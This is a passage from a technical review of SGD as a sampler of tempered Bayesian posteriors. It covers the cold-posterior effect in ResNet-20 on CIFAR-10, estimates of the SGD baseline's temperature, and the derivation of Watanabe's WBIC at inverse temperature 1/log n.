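| ConvNet, CIFAR-100 | 8 / 96 | 0.00056 to 0.022 | 0.00056 to 0.0061 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 / 32 | 0.00018 to 0.010 | 0.0010 to 0.0072 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 4 / 48 | 0.00056 to 0.022 | 0.0010 to 0.0061 |

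Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose these ranges by excluding runs that had not settled and runs at learning rates so large that training was close to a random walk. The steady increase in temperature was therefore shown only for intermediate learning rates.

The follow-up paper instead calculated temperature from the gradient noise as ησ²/(2B), with σ² averaged over the weights. This temperature sometimes fell as the learning rate rose. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a weight decay of 0.1, it fell between learning rates of 0.1 and about 0.3, then rose again. The noise variance also changed with the settings, mainly with the product ηγ.

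That paper also derives how temperature depends on the learning rate in ordinary training with weight decay, where the length of the weight vector is free to change. Noise pushes the weights outwards and weight decay pulls them in. Let σ² be the single-example noise variance per weight, measured at length 1. The two forces balance at a length r with r⁴ = ησ²(d − 1)/(2Bγ). Substituting the effective learning rate η/r² into the temperature formula gives

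τ = √(ηγσ²/(2B(d − 1))).

Doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay therefore raises the temperature by only about 41%, if σ² stays the same. Weight decay does not act as a prior here, because the length of the weights has no effect on the network's output.

### Networks that can fit their training data

Overparameterised networks, which can reach 100% training accuracy, behaved like the small networks at moderate learning rates. Their loss and entropy stabilised, and their temperature rose with the learning rate as a power law with a close exponent. The evidence is more limited, since the usable learning rates for the ConvNet on CIFAR-10 span only a factor of five.

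The larger networks also had much lower temperatures at the same learning rate, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues attribute to their higher entropy. The trace temperature also predicts lower values for larger networks, because it divides the total noise by the number of weights. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of the width, so the ConvNet of width 64 has about 64 times as many weights as the one of width 8.

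At small learning rates, the loss and entropy of the large networks kept falling and never reached a stationary state, so the procedure could not be applied. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead computed the ratio of the changes in U and S over the course of each run, and it decayed steadily towards zero in every network. For the ConvNet on CIFAR-100, the raw ratio often went negative, and they had to smooth the curves first. They conclude that the stationary state is a single point at the minimum, so the temperature drops abruptly to zero below some learning rate.

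The conclusion is plausible, but the decaying ratio is poor evidence for it, because any run that converges would show the same decay. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise, would show it when converging to a quadratic minimum. The excess loss would fall as the square of the distance to the minimum, and the estimated entropy would fall as d times the logarithm of that distance. The ratio would then be 2/d times the excess loss, which is positive and shrinks to zero. The stronger evidence is that the gradient noise shrank in these runs and that they kept improving while the small networks levelled off. The follow-up paper also found that the trace of the noise covariance kept falling at small learning rates in an overparameterised ResNet-18.

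### Signal and noise near the minimum

Sadrtdinov and colleagues explain the difference by the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradients, which is the length of the full gradient divided by the root-mean-square deviation of single-example gradients from it. In a small network, the noise persists at the minimum, so the ratio falls towards zero as SGD approaches, and the noise eventually stops SGD from getting closer. In a network that fits every example, the noise vanishes together with the full gradient. At a small distance δ from the minimum in the direction of a unit vector r, the gradient of example i is δH_i r and the full gradient is δHr, where H_i and H are the Hessians of that example's loss and of the full loss. The δ therefore cancels from the ratio, which stays constant and positive as SGD approaches the minimum.

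They illustrate this with a loss on an ordinary sphere, where each training example is a great circle and its loss at a point is the squared distance from that point to the circle's plane. Two great circles always cross, so two examples can both have zero loss, but three generally share no point. With two examples, SGD converged until they stopped it at a loss of 10⁻¹⁶. With three, it kept fluctuating around the minimum, more widely at larger learning rates.

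The trained networks only partly fit this account. In the overparameterised ConvNet on CIFAR-10, the signal-to-noise ratio kept falling, and single-example gradients shrank as the 0.78 power of the full gradient instead of in proportion to it. The exponent approached 1 when the ConvNet was trained on smaller subsets of the images. A ResNet-18 of width 48 on CIFAR-100 did show a stable ratio. The ConvNet may not be strictly overparameterised, in which case its noise would eventually stop shrinking and its temperature would end at a small positive value.

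### Converting to posterior units

Since U is an average loss, the measured temperature is τ, and T = nτ. Both CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images, so the ordinary posterior (T = 1) has τ = 0.00002. Sadrtdinov and colleagues plot their temperatures without printing values, but the stationary loss gives a rough idea of their scale. The ConvNet of width 8 has 24,408 trainable weights. If its loss settled 0.1 above the minimum, and the loss were quadratic in every direction, τ would be 0.1 ÷ (24,408 / 2), or about 0.000008. Then nβ would be about 122,000 and T about 0.41, a moderately cold posterior.

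The inferred temperature depends heavily on the quadratic assumption, because the same stationary loss is compatible with a cold or a warm posterior depending on λ. *Learning Capacity* (Chen, Chang and Chaudhari, 2023) estimated an effective number of parameters for trained networks from how fast the test loss falls as the training set grows. It treats the number of samples as the inverse temperature, so its temperature is T = 1 by definition and not a measurement of SGD. In regular models the learning capacity equals d/2, the same as λ, but for two networks on CIFAR-10 it was only 1.7% and 1.9% of the number of weights. If λ were 2% of the weights in the small ConvNet, the same excess loss of 0.1 would mean τ ≈ 0.0002, nβ ≈ 4,900 and T ≈ 10.

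The slope dU/dS can in principle distinguish between them, but the entropy estimate multiplies the logarithm of a distance by the full dimension d, so it is least reliable if only a small fraction of the directions responds to temperature.

### When η/B affects performance

None of this settles whether the temperature affects test error. In *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023) trained fully connected and convolutional networks on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying η/B, the scale of the initial weights and the number of training examples. They used the hinge loss, which is zero for an example once the network classifies it correctly by a set margin, and stopped training when the total loss reached zero. No gradient noise remains at that point, so these runs never sample a stationary distribution, and η/B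 can affect the trained network only through the path training takes.

Multiplying the network's output by a factor α controls the initial scale. At large α, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear model, a regime called "lazy". At small α, the weights must move far, and the network learns features of the data.

With small batches, test error, training time and the change in the weights depended on η and B only through η/B. This ratio had an effect only above a threshold, which fell roughly as n^(−a) with training set size n. In the lazy regime, the threshold is where noise moves the weights by an amount comparable to their initial size. In the feature-learning regime, it is where the movement due to noise exceeds the growth that happens early in training even without noise.

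| Network and data | Exponent a, lazy | Exponent a, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The uncertainty on each exponent is about 0.2. A threshold at a fixed posterior temperature would give a = 1, because T is proportional to nη/B when the gradient variance stays the same. Smith and Le's best batch size fits that pattern because it grew in proportion to n, but the lazy exponents don't fit. At a = 0.5, a sixteenfold larger training set lowers the threshold in η/B by a factor of 4, which raises T at the threshold by a factor of 4. No single Bayesian temperature therefore marks where noise begins to matter in these networks.

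Sclocchi and colleagues attribute the threshold to what happens at the end of training. Noise enlarges the weights in directions that are irrelevant to the task, so the useful weights must grow further before the network can fit the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. A larger training set contains examples closer to that boundary, which amplifies the effect. In a linear classifier on artificial data, the irrelevant weights grew in proportion to η/B, independent of n. The useful weight grew in proportion to η/B times a power of n, and the exponent of n depended on how rare examples near the boundary were. Cross-entropy with early stopping gave the same exponents for the fully connected network on MNIST.

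Above the threshold, noise can lower or raise test error. Feature-learning networks reached the lowest test errors, at a value of η/B that stayed a fixed fraction of the largest value at which training converged. In the lazy regime, noise raised the error of the convolutional network trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. With more images, the error first rose with η/B and then fell. Sclocchi and colleagues leave open what determines whether noise raises or lowers the error.

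## The cold-posterior effect on CIFAR-10 and the temperature of SGD

Changing η/B alters a network's temperature only indirectly, but samplers that add their own noise let the experimenter choose T. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues used such a sampler to produce an ensemble of networks that classified CIFAR-10 images. At T = 1 the ensemble predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, but at low temperatures it predicted better. This suggests that SGD works well because it also samples a cold posterior. To judge that explanation, we need to know why cooling helps and what temperature SGD had in this experiment.

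### The ResNet-20 experiment

Wenzel and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers and about 273,000 parameters, on 50,000 images augmented with random flips and shifts. They gave every weight a standard normal prior and tempered the prior together with the likelihood.

Their sampler is SGD with momentum plus Gaussian noise. In SGD's units, each step adds noise of variance 2(1 − m)ηT/n to the velocity of every weight, so at T = 0 the algorithm is ordinary SGD with momentum. To make the sampling more accurate, a preconditioner rescales each layer's updates, and the step size falls from its maximum to zero over cycles of 50 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The sampler ran for 1,500 epochs with η = 0.1, m = 0.98 and B = 128. After the first 150 epochs it saved one network at the end of each cycle, and the ensemble averaged the predicted probabilities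 of these 27 networks.

The SGD network reached a test accuracy of 92.22%, while the ensemble at T = 1 reached only 88.2%, with a cross-entropy of 0.358. Wenzel and colleagues lowered T as far as 0.0001. Accuracy and cross-entropy both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and at 0.0001 the ensemble still did better than at T = 1 and better than a single SGD network.

The paper plots the results at the best temperature but doesn't list the values. Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) replicated the experiment with the same sampler in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*. They got 88.4% accuracy at T = 1 and 92.8% at T ≈ 0.08, where the cross-entropy was 0.232. Their SGD network reached 91.9%. Izmailov and colleagues got 91.1% at T = 0.1 in another rerun. Sampling therefore becomes more accurate than SGD somewhere near T = 0.1, though this comparison mixes different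 runs. In units of nβ, the ordinary posterior is at 50,000, the best temperature in the replication at about 640,000, and T = 0.0001 at 500 million.

Wenzel and colleagues also found the effect in text classification, where a network that classified film reviews did best at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. They found that earlier researchers had cooled their posteriors too, sometimes by accident. One paper had used T = 1/√n because of a mistake in its code. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

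### Errors in the sampler

One possible explanation is that the sampler did not sample at T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with two estimates of the sampler's temperature. The kinetic temperature comes from the size of the velocities. The configurational temperature is the average of w·∇U(w)/d, where U is the total loss including the prior. The dot product w·∇U(w) is the one in Yaida's relation for SGD, with the origin as the reference point.

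With the preconditioner and the cycles, the configurational temperature was 0.94 at a nominal T of 1, and accuracy was 88.2%. With neither, the temperature was 1.7, 51 of the 132 groups of weights were too hot, and accuracy was 86.9%. Poor simulation therefore lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, while the gap to SGD is four points.

Other checks supported the same conclusion. The best temperature stayed below 1 for batch sizes from 32 to 256. Extrapolating to an infinitely large ensemble lowered the cross-entropy at T = 1 only to 0.341. On small artificial datasets generated by networks drawn from a prior, the sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both did best at T = 1, as expected when the model is correct.

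The checks are less reassuring at low temperatures, where Ng and colleagues expect the simulation to be less accurate because minibatch noise and step-size errors grow relative to the injected noise. A nominal temperature of 0.0001 may therefore be higher in practice.

Approximation error matters more in variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that when the posterior is Gaussian, a suitable temperature below 1 makes the fitted distribution's predictions match those of the exact posterior. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) studies linear networks, where the best variational approximation does not depend on the data once the network is wide enough. Cooling reduces the penalty that causes this.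 In these cases, a cold temperature corrects for errors in the approximation, so its benefit does not imply that the exact posterior is poor.

### Data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code with and without augmentation. They also replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each example separately and so keeps the likelihood well defined.

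| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Cross-entropy, T = 1 | Cross-entropy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling helped with augmentation and hurt without it, whichever normalisation the network used.

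They then ran HMC with the full training set at every step, which removes minibatch noise. The computation used 512 specialised processors and was equivalent to 60 million epochs of SGD. At T = 1 and without augmentation, a ResNet-20 trained on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for a single SGD network and 88.5% for an ensemble of 50 SGD networks. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and likelihood of six temperatures between 0.03 and 10.

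Data augmentation may favour cold posteriors because it makes the amount of data ambiguous. If a training image has K altered versions, the usual procedure averages their log-likelihoods and counts them as one example. Treating them as K separate observations would count the image K times, which is the same as setting T = 1/K. Izmailov and colleagues consider a lower temperature reasonable for this reason. Wenzel and colleagues disagree, because they treat the alteration as a hidden random variable and conclude that the sample size n should stay at the number of original images.

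Attempts to correct for data augmentation have not removed the whole cold-posterior effect. Ng and colleagues cite Nabarro and colleagues, who found that it persisted after the model accounted for the dependence between augmented copies, and Kapoor and colleagues, who found that adjusting the power of the likelihood to match the number of augmentations was not enough. Ng and colleagues' own runs without augmentation still showed a mild effect, with 89.1% accuracy at T = 1 and 89.9% at the temperature they chose.

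Wenzel and colleagues also tested a network with filter response normalisation and no augmentation. Its accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at T = 0.0193, but its cross-entropy was practically the same at both temperatures. Augmentation therefore accounts for most of the effect on CIFAR-10, and the remainder is small enough to depend on the details of the sampler.

### The prior

A standard normal prior on the weights implies strong beliefs about the network's predictions. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from this prior, each network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Such a prior could keep the T = 1 posterior away from good solutions. Cooling would weaken the prior's influence relative to the data if only the likelihood were tempered. Here both are tempered, so cooling leaves their balance unchanged and only concentrates the posterior around its points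 of highest density.

Wenzel and colleagues varied the prior's variance and tried scaling the prior by layer, but the best temperature remained well below 1. The cold-posterior effect grew stronger in larger fully connected networks.

Ng and colleagues review experiments by Fortuin and colleagues in which priors with heavier tails did better at T = 1. With these priors, T = 1 was the best temperature for accuracy and likelihood, but the results were still worse than those of a cooled posterior with a Gaussian prior. The best temperature therefore matched Bayes' rule partly because peak performance was lower. Izmailov and colleagues found that their HMC results depended little on the prior, and HMC beat SGD at every prior variance they tried.

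The best temperature can also be above 1. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) solves a family of generative models exactly and finds best temperatures both below and above 1. It also tests the prediction on a Bayesian version of a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic samples. There the best temperature was below 1 when the prior was narrow and above 1 when it was wide.

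### Labels that are cleaner than the model assumes

People chose the images in CIFAR-10 partly because their labels were clear. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) argues that this curation changes the likelihood. Suppose that S people label each image independently, and that an image enters the dataset only if they all agree. If the model assigns probability p to the label, the probability that all S people choose it is p^S, which is the tempered likelihood at T = 1/S.

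The argument also answers an objection from Wenzel and colleagues. The power p^{1/T} is not a proper likelihood in classification, because the powers no longer sum to one over the classes. They showed that adding an extra outcome with the remaining probability restores the sum, but rejected this as un-Bayesian because the outcome can never occur. Under curation, the extra outcome is the case in which the labellers disagree and the image is discarded.

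The paper tested the idea by adding noise to the labels, which destroys the pattern that curation creates. As the noise increased, the advantage of cold posteriors disappeared and then reversed, so that temperatures close to 1 performed better. This is good evidence that label quality affects the best temperature, but it is less clear that curation explains all of the effect on CIFAR-10. Curation alone would explain a best temperature of 0.08 only if about 13 labellers had agreed on each image. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) also notes that modelling the label noise correctly removes only part of the effect.

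### Underfitting

*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, brings these explanations together by showing that a wrong prior or likelihood produces a cold-posterior effect only when the resulting Bayesian posterior underfits, meaning it fits the training data less closely than it should. It also shows that cold posteriors are ordinary posteriors under a different prior and likelihood, so tuning T amounts to choosing a better model.

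Ng and colleagues derive a version of the underfitting condition for when both the prior and likelihood are tempered. They update the posterior with one new example from the true distribution and consider how this changes its average loss on the old training data, including the prior term. If that loss falls on average, a slightly colder posterior predicts better, and if it rises, a slightly warmer one does. T = 1 is the best temperature only if the loss stays the same on average, which is not guaranteed when the model is wrong.

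A rough calculation shows why a ResNet-20 might underfit at T = 1. The expected excess training loss of a sample is about λT/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. If λ were half the number of parameters, as in a regular model, the excess loss at T = 1 would be 2.7. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the formula cannot apply with that value of λ. If λ were 2% of the number of parameters, about the level Chen and colleagues estimated for other networks on CIFAR-10, the excess loss would be 0.11 at T = 1 and 0.009 at T = 0.08. Even then, an SGD network easily reaches a lower training loss than a T = 1 sample.

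### When temperature stops mattering

In simple models with plenty of data, the choice of T makes almost no difference to predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for likelihoods raised to any power β between two fixed positive limits, even if the model is incorrect. As n grows, the posterior concentrates around one parameter value, so the averaged prediction becomes indistinguishable from the prediction at the best-fitting value.

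McLatchie and colleagues' simplest example estimates the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. With a flat prior and 1,000 observations, a direct calculation gives an average KL divergence from the true distribution to the prediction of 0.00050 at T = 1 and 0.00052 at T = 10. The choice of temperature can matter with little data. In a coin-flip example, they still found some datasets of 100 flips for which particular temperatures predicted better.

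The theorem also covers β that shrinks as n grows, provided nβ goes to infinity. Constant-rate SGD does not meet this condition, because with equal noise its nβ is 2B/(ησ²), which does not depend on n. More data therefore need not make SGD's temperature irrelevant unless η/B also falls.

Neural networks fail the conditions for another reason, since their posteriors do not concentrate around a single parameter value. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet their assumptions. Ng and colleagues use a formula by Watanabe that does cover singular models. Averaged over training sets, the test loss of the tempered posterior's prediction is

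L₀ + (1/n)[(λ − ν(β))/β + ν(β)],

plus smaller terms. Here L₀ is the lowest loss the model can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation, which measures how much the log-likelihood of each example varies over the posterior. In a regular, well-specified model λ and ν both equal d/2, so the bracket is d/2 at every temperature, in agreement with McLatchie and colleagues. In a singular model ν depends on β in a way that nobody has worked out in general, so the formula does not give the best temperature.

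### Choosing the temperature from data

Ng and colleagues estimate a good temperature with a single SGD run. They raise the model's class probabilities to the power β, rescale them to sum to one, and fit β together with the weights, using a validation set to decide when to stop. On augmented CIFAR-10 the fitted β averaged 12.8, which gave the accuracy of 92.8% reported above. A search over nine temperatures reached the same accuracy but took about eight times as long. Without augmentation the fitted β was 10.4 with a standard error of 9.5, so this estimate is very imprecise.

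They also use the same normal distribution with unknown mean to argue that T = 1 need not be best even when the model is correct. With a flat prior and the correct variance s², their formula for the best temperature becomes T = n x̄²/s², where x̄ is the average of the data and the true mean is 0. This is below 1 for about two thirds of datasets, but its average over datasets is exactly 1, and T = 1 also minimises the average divergence if one temperature is used for all datasets. The best temperature in this example therefore varies by chance, which gives no reason to expect it to be systematically cold.

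In reinforcement learning, data are scarce at first and uncertainty guides behaviour. *Priors Matter* tested Bayesian Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each action, on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Across five temperatures, with 50 runs each, scores were higher at lower temperatures. This is surprising if one expects agents to need accurate uncertainty estimates to explore. Image augmentation of the kind used on CIFAR-10 can't explain the result unless the agents also used it, so other kinds of misspecification probably contribute.

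### The temperature of the SGD baseline

Wenzel and colleagues trained their SGD baseline with B = 128, m = 0.9 and a weight decay of 0.002. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell in four steps to 0.00005 over 200 epochs. At the initial learning rate, nη/(2B(1 − m)) is about 195, so the trace temperature T is about 195 Tr(C)/d. With d ≈ 273,000, T equals 1 when Tr(C) is about 1,400. Wenzel and colleagues do not report Tr(C), so the evidence supports only a range for their baseline's temperature.

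Their temperature readings give one estimate of Tr(C)/d. The run without a preconditioner or cycles had η = 0.1 and m = 0.98, so nη/(2B(1 − m)) was 977. Minibatch noise should have raised its temperature from 1 to 1 + 977 Tr(C)/d. The reading of 1.7 implies that Tr(C)/d was about 0.0007. This is probably an overestimate for that run, because large steps also raise the sampler's temperature. With the same noise, the SGD baseline would start at T ≈ 0.14.

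That figure is too low if SGD's weights were smaller than the sampler's. Batch normalisation makes the output independent of the weights' length in most layers, so halving every weight quadruples the noise variance. The loss gradient is also perpendicular to these weights, so with a standard normal prior the configurational temperature reduces to the mean squared weight, which was therefore about 1.7 for the sampler. The baseline's weight decay was a hundred times stronger than this prior (0.002 compared with 1/n = 0.00002) and would have kept its weights much smaller.

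The weight-decay formula from Sadrtdinov and colleagues' follow-up paper, τ = √(ηγσ²/(2B(d − 1))), accounts for this. The sampler's reading gives a noise variance per weight at length 1 of σ² = 0.0007 × 1.7 × 273,000 ≈ 330. With an effective learning rate of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, τ is about 0.0001 and T is about 4.9. If the paper's weight-decay coefficient multiplies |w|² without the usual factor of ½, T is about 6.9.

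The table shows both estimates over the learning-rate schedule. The last column assumes that the length of the weights adjusts under weight decay. This adjustment takes about three epochs at η = 0.01 but hundreds at η = 0.0001, so the length hardly changes late in training.

| Epochs | η | nη/(2B(1 − m)) | T, weights as large as the sampler's | T at the end of the stage, length set by weight decay |
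|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–80 | 0.1 | 195 | 0.14 | 4.9 |
| 81–120 | 0.01 | 19.5 | 0.014 | 1.5 |
| 121–160 | 0.001 | 1.95 | 0.0014 | 0.26 |
| 161–180 | 0.0001 | 0.195 | 0.00014 | 0.026 |
| 181–200 | 0.00005 | 0.098 | 0.00007 | 0.013 |

Both columns are based on the assumption that the noise depends only on the length of the weights, but the noise also falls as the network fits the training images, so the later entries are probably too high. On this evidence, the baseline started somewhere between moderately cold and warm, more likely warm, and ended very cold.

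These temperatures describe the noise at each stage, but the weights may not have had time to adjust to it. In the last 40 epochs, the weights move too slowly along directions with curvature below about 0.1 to reach their new stationary spread, so they keep some of the wider spread from earlier stages.

### Whether a cold temperature explains SGD's accuracy

At the end of training, SGD's temperature is in the range where the sampler predicts well. This is weak evidence because the range is very wide. The ensemble beat a single SGD network at temperatures from 0.0001 to about 0.1, so almost any schedule that ends with a small learning rate would produce a match. The schedule also takes SGD through many temperatures, and the theory does not specify which one to compare with the sampler's.

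Even if their trace temperatures matched exactly, the two distributions could differ in shape, which can affect a network's predictions. Wenzel and colleagues got their best cross-entropy with their smallest batches, which raise the temperature most. They suggested that the uneven noise from small batches might help generalisation, but did not test this.

Another difficulty is that the baseline is one network, while the sampler's result is an average over 27. Izmailov and colleagues found that individual HMC samples at T = 1 predict worse than SGD solutions, and that averaging more than makes up for this on ordinary test images. For a small network classifying handwritten digits, with heavy noise added to the test images, SGD's accuracy was near 60% and that of a single T = 1 sample was only about 20%. Sampling at T = 0.001 closed the gap. For a single network, therefore, a low temperature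 mostly means a low training loss. Full-batch gradient descent with no noise would also reach a low training loss, so SGD's advantage over a single T = 1 sample doesn't require it to sample from any distribution.

Izmailov and colleagues trained with SGD without data augmentation and lowered the learning rate to zero, so their runs ended as cold as possible. A single network still scored six percentage points below the T = 1 ensemble, and averaging 50 such networks recovered most of the difference. In the experiment of Wenzel and colleagues, which used augmentation, SGD scored higher than the T = 1 ensemble. SGD ended cold in both cases, so its temperature alone can't explain why it beat the ensemble in only one of them.

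A stronger test would hold the learning rate constant, average the predictions of many SGD iterates, and compare this ensemble with one from a Langevin sampler at the same trace temperature, prior and augmentation. If SGD were a cold-posterior sampler in the relevant sense, the two ensembles should agree on individual test images as well as in overall accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues made this kind of comparison between HMC and other methods at T = 1. Standard SGLD's accuracy was within half a point of HMC's, but the two gave the same top prediction on only 91.5% of test images. An ensemble of 50 SGD networks also agreed with HMC on 91.5% of images, and a single SGD network on 85.5%.

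## The inverse temperature 1/log n in Watanabe's WBIC

Experimenters choose cold posteriors because they predict well. Bayesian statistics also uses a warm temperature, T = log n, to compare models. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, showed that the average total loss at this temperature, called WBIC, approximates a model's negative log evidence.

### The evidence for a singular model

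The negative logarithm of the evidence, the criterion by which Smith and Le compared minima, is the Bayesian free energy,

F = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and of two models with equal prior odds, the one with the smaller F is the more probable. The integral runs over every parameter, so direct computation is impractical for most models. In regular models the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids it with the approximation nL_n(ŵ) + (d/2) log n, where ŵ is the maximum-likelihood parameter. The second term is there because the data rule out all but a fraction of the prior's volume, and this fraction shrinks as n^(−d/2).

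In a singular model the fraction shrinks as n^(−λ) instead, where λ is the learning coefficient, so that

F ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n.

Here w₀ is a parameter that minimises the expected loss. The full expansion also has a bounded random term and, when the multiplicity is above one, a term in log log n. Algebraic geometry gives a procedure for finding λ, but λ depends on the distribution that generated the data, which is unknown in practice. WBIC estimates F without requiring the value of λ.

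### Where 1/log n comes from

Let F(β) be the same quantity with nβL_n in the exponent instead of nL_n. At β = 0 only the prior remains, so F(0) = 0, and F(1) is the free energy. Differentiating with respect to β gives the average total loss under the tempered posterior, which we write E_β[nL_n]. Hence

**F = ∫₀¹ E_β[nL_n] dβ.**

This is thermodynamic integration, which *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Friel, McKeone and colleagues, 2015) traces back to work by Kirkwood in 1935. Using it directly means running a sampler at many values of β between 0 and 1 and adding up the averages, which takes a lot of computation. But the average of a continuous function over an interval equals its value at some point in the interval, so a single temperature would be enough if we knew which one.

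Three steps find it:

1. When nβ is large, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ). The average total loss is therefore about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β.
2. The free energy is about nL_n(w₀) + λ log n.
3. The two are equal when 1/β = log n.

The logarithm in step 2 is the integral of the curve in step 1. The formula λ/β holds down to about β = 1/n, where the whole training set has the weight of one example. Below that, the prior limits the loss, so this part of the range adds only a bounded amount. The integral of λ/β from 1/n to 1 is λ log n. When λ/β is set equal to λ log n, λ cancels, so the same temperature works for models with very different learning coefficients.

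### Watanabe's theorems

Watanabe proves this under conditions that include a bounded parameter space and an analytic log-likelihood. The second condition rules out ReLU networks. The model need not contain the true distribution, but if it doesn't and is also singular, one of the conditions can fail.

The first result holds for any dataset. The average total loss falls as β rises, and exactly one value β* between 0 and 1 makes it equal to F. The second result concerns β = β₀/log n, where β₀ is any positive constant:

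E_β[nL_n] = nL_n(w₀) + λ log n/β₀ + U_n √(λ log n/(2β₀)) + a bounded term.

U_n is a random variable with mean zero that approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The expansion is valid for every β₀, but its leading terms match those of F only at β₀ = 1. The exact temperature fluctuates around that value:

β* ≈ (1/log n)(1 + U_n/√(2λ log n)).

In regular models U_n is zero, and WBIC agrees with BIC up to an error that vanishes as n grows. In some singular models U_n is not zero, and the fluctuation shrinks very slowly. For example, the model from the first section sets a normal mean to w² and has λ = 1/4. If the true mean is 0, calculating U_n from Watanabe's proof gives a standard deviation of about 0.68. At n = 50,000, the penalty λ log n is 2.7, the random term has a standard deviation of about 0.8, and β* varies by about 30% from one dataset to another.

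Because the expansion holds for every β₀, two temperatures are enough to estimate λ:

λ ≈ (E_β₁[nL_n] − E_β₂[nL_n]) / (1/β₁ − 1/β₂).

The unknown nL_n(w₀) cancels in the numerator. Watanabe tested both uses on reduced-rank regression, a linear map from six inputs to six outputs through H hidden dimensions. The true rank was 3, and each of the 100 datasets had 500 examples, so β was 0.16. WBIC was lowest at H = 3 for all 100 datasets. The estimates of λ, which used the inverse temperatures 1/log n and 1.5/log n, averaged 13.44 at H = 3, where the exact value is 13.5 and half the parameter count is 18. At H = 6 they averaged 16.53, where the exact value is 17 and half the parameter count is 36.

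### A normal mean, and n = 50,000

A regular model with one parameter shows how accurate the temperature is. The data come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the model has to find the mean. The prior is normal with variance v and, to keep the formulas short, is centred on the sample mean. Measured from the lowest possible total loss,

- the average total loss at β is 1/(2(β + 1/(nv))),
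- the free energy is ½ log(1 + nv),
- the exact temperature is therefore β* = 1/log(1 + nv) − 1/(nv).

| n | Prior variance v | Free energy | WBIC | β* | 1/log n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 0.207 | 0.217 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.61 | 2.30 | 0.108 | 0.217 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 5.410 | 5.409 | 0.0924 | 0.0924 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 7.71 | 5.41 | 0.065 | 0.092 |

At n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, β is about 0.092, T is about 10.8 and nβ is about 4,600.

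With v = 1 the prior carries as much information as one observation, and WBIC is nearly exact. The wider prior adds ½ log 100 = 2.3 to the free energy at every n. WBIC omits this term because at β = 1/log n the data outweigh either prior. The theorems still hold, since a constant error becomes negligible relative to log n, but log n grows so slowly that the prior can matter as much as the data for any realistic training set.

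### Why WBIC overestimates the evidence

In the table, WBIC is always below the free energy, so it overestimates the evidence. Friel and colleagues found the same tendency in most of their tests. In one, two regression models predict the strength of 42 pine specimens from different density measurements. The inverse temperature 1/log 42 is about 0.27, while β* was about 0.19. WBIC gave log evidence of −308.3 and −299.8 for the two models, and the exact values are −310.1 and −301.7. The two errors were almost equal, so they nearly cancelled when the models were compared.

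The prior had a large effect here too. On medical records of 532 women, with a wide prior, WBIC gave a log evidence of −251.5, while a Laplace approximation gave −257.3. WBIC took less than a tenth of the computing time of integration over many temperatures. Friel and colleagues then switched to what they call unit information priors, meant to carry the weight of a single observation. WBIC now matched the other methods on the medical data but underestimated the log evidence on the pine data by about 4. As printed, though, both priors are far stronger than one observation (the pine prior gives the intercept the weight of 3,528 observations), so these two tests are weak evidence of how WBIC performs with true unit information priors.

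Imai (2019), in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion*, identified the bounded term in WBIC, averaged over datasets:

E[WBIC] = E[nL_n(w₀)] + λ log n − ν(1/log n) + a vanishing term.

The last quantity is the singular fluctuation, which came up in the previous section in the formula for test loss. At inverse temperature β its definition is

ν(β) = the large-n limit of (β/2) E[Σ Var_β(log p(x_i|w))],

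where the variance is over the tempered posterior and the sum is over training examples. It also sets the gap between test and training loss. For a parameter drawn from the tempered posterior, the expected test loss exceeds the training loss by 2ν(β)/n.

In a regular, well-specified model, ν stays at d/2 as β changes. For a singular model whose loss rises as the fourth power, like the w² model, *Dead Directions* (2026) calculates ν as 0.157 at β = 1/2 and 0.193 at β = 2. Extending that calculation to WBIC's inverse temperature at n = 50,000 gives about 0.14.

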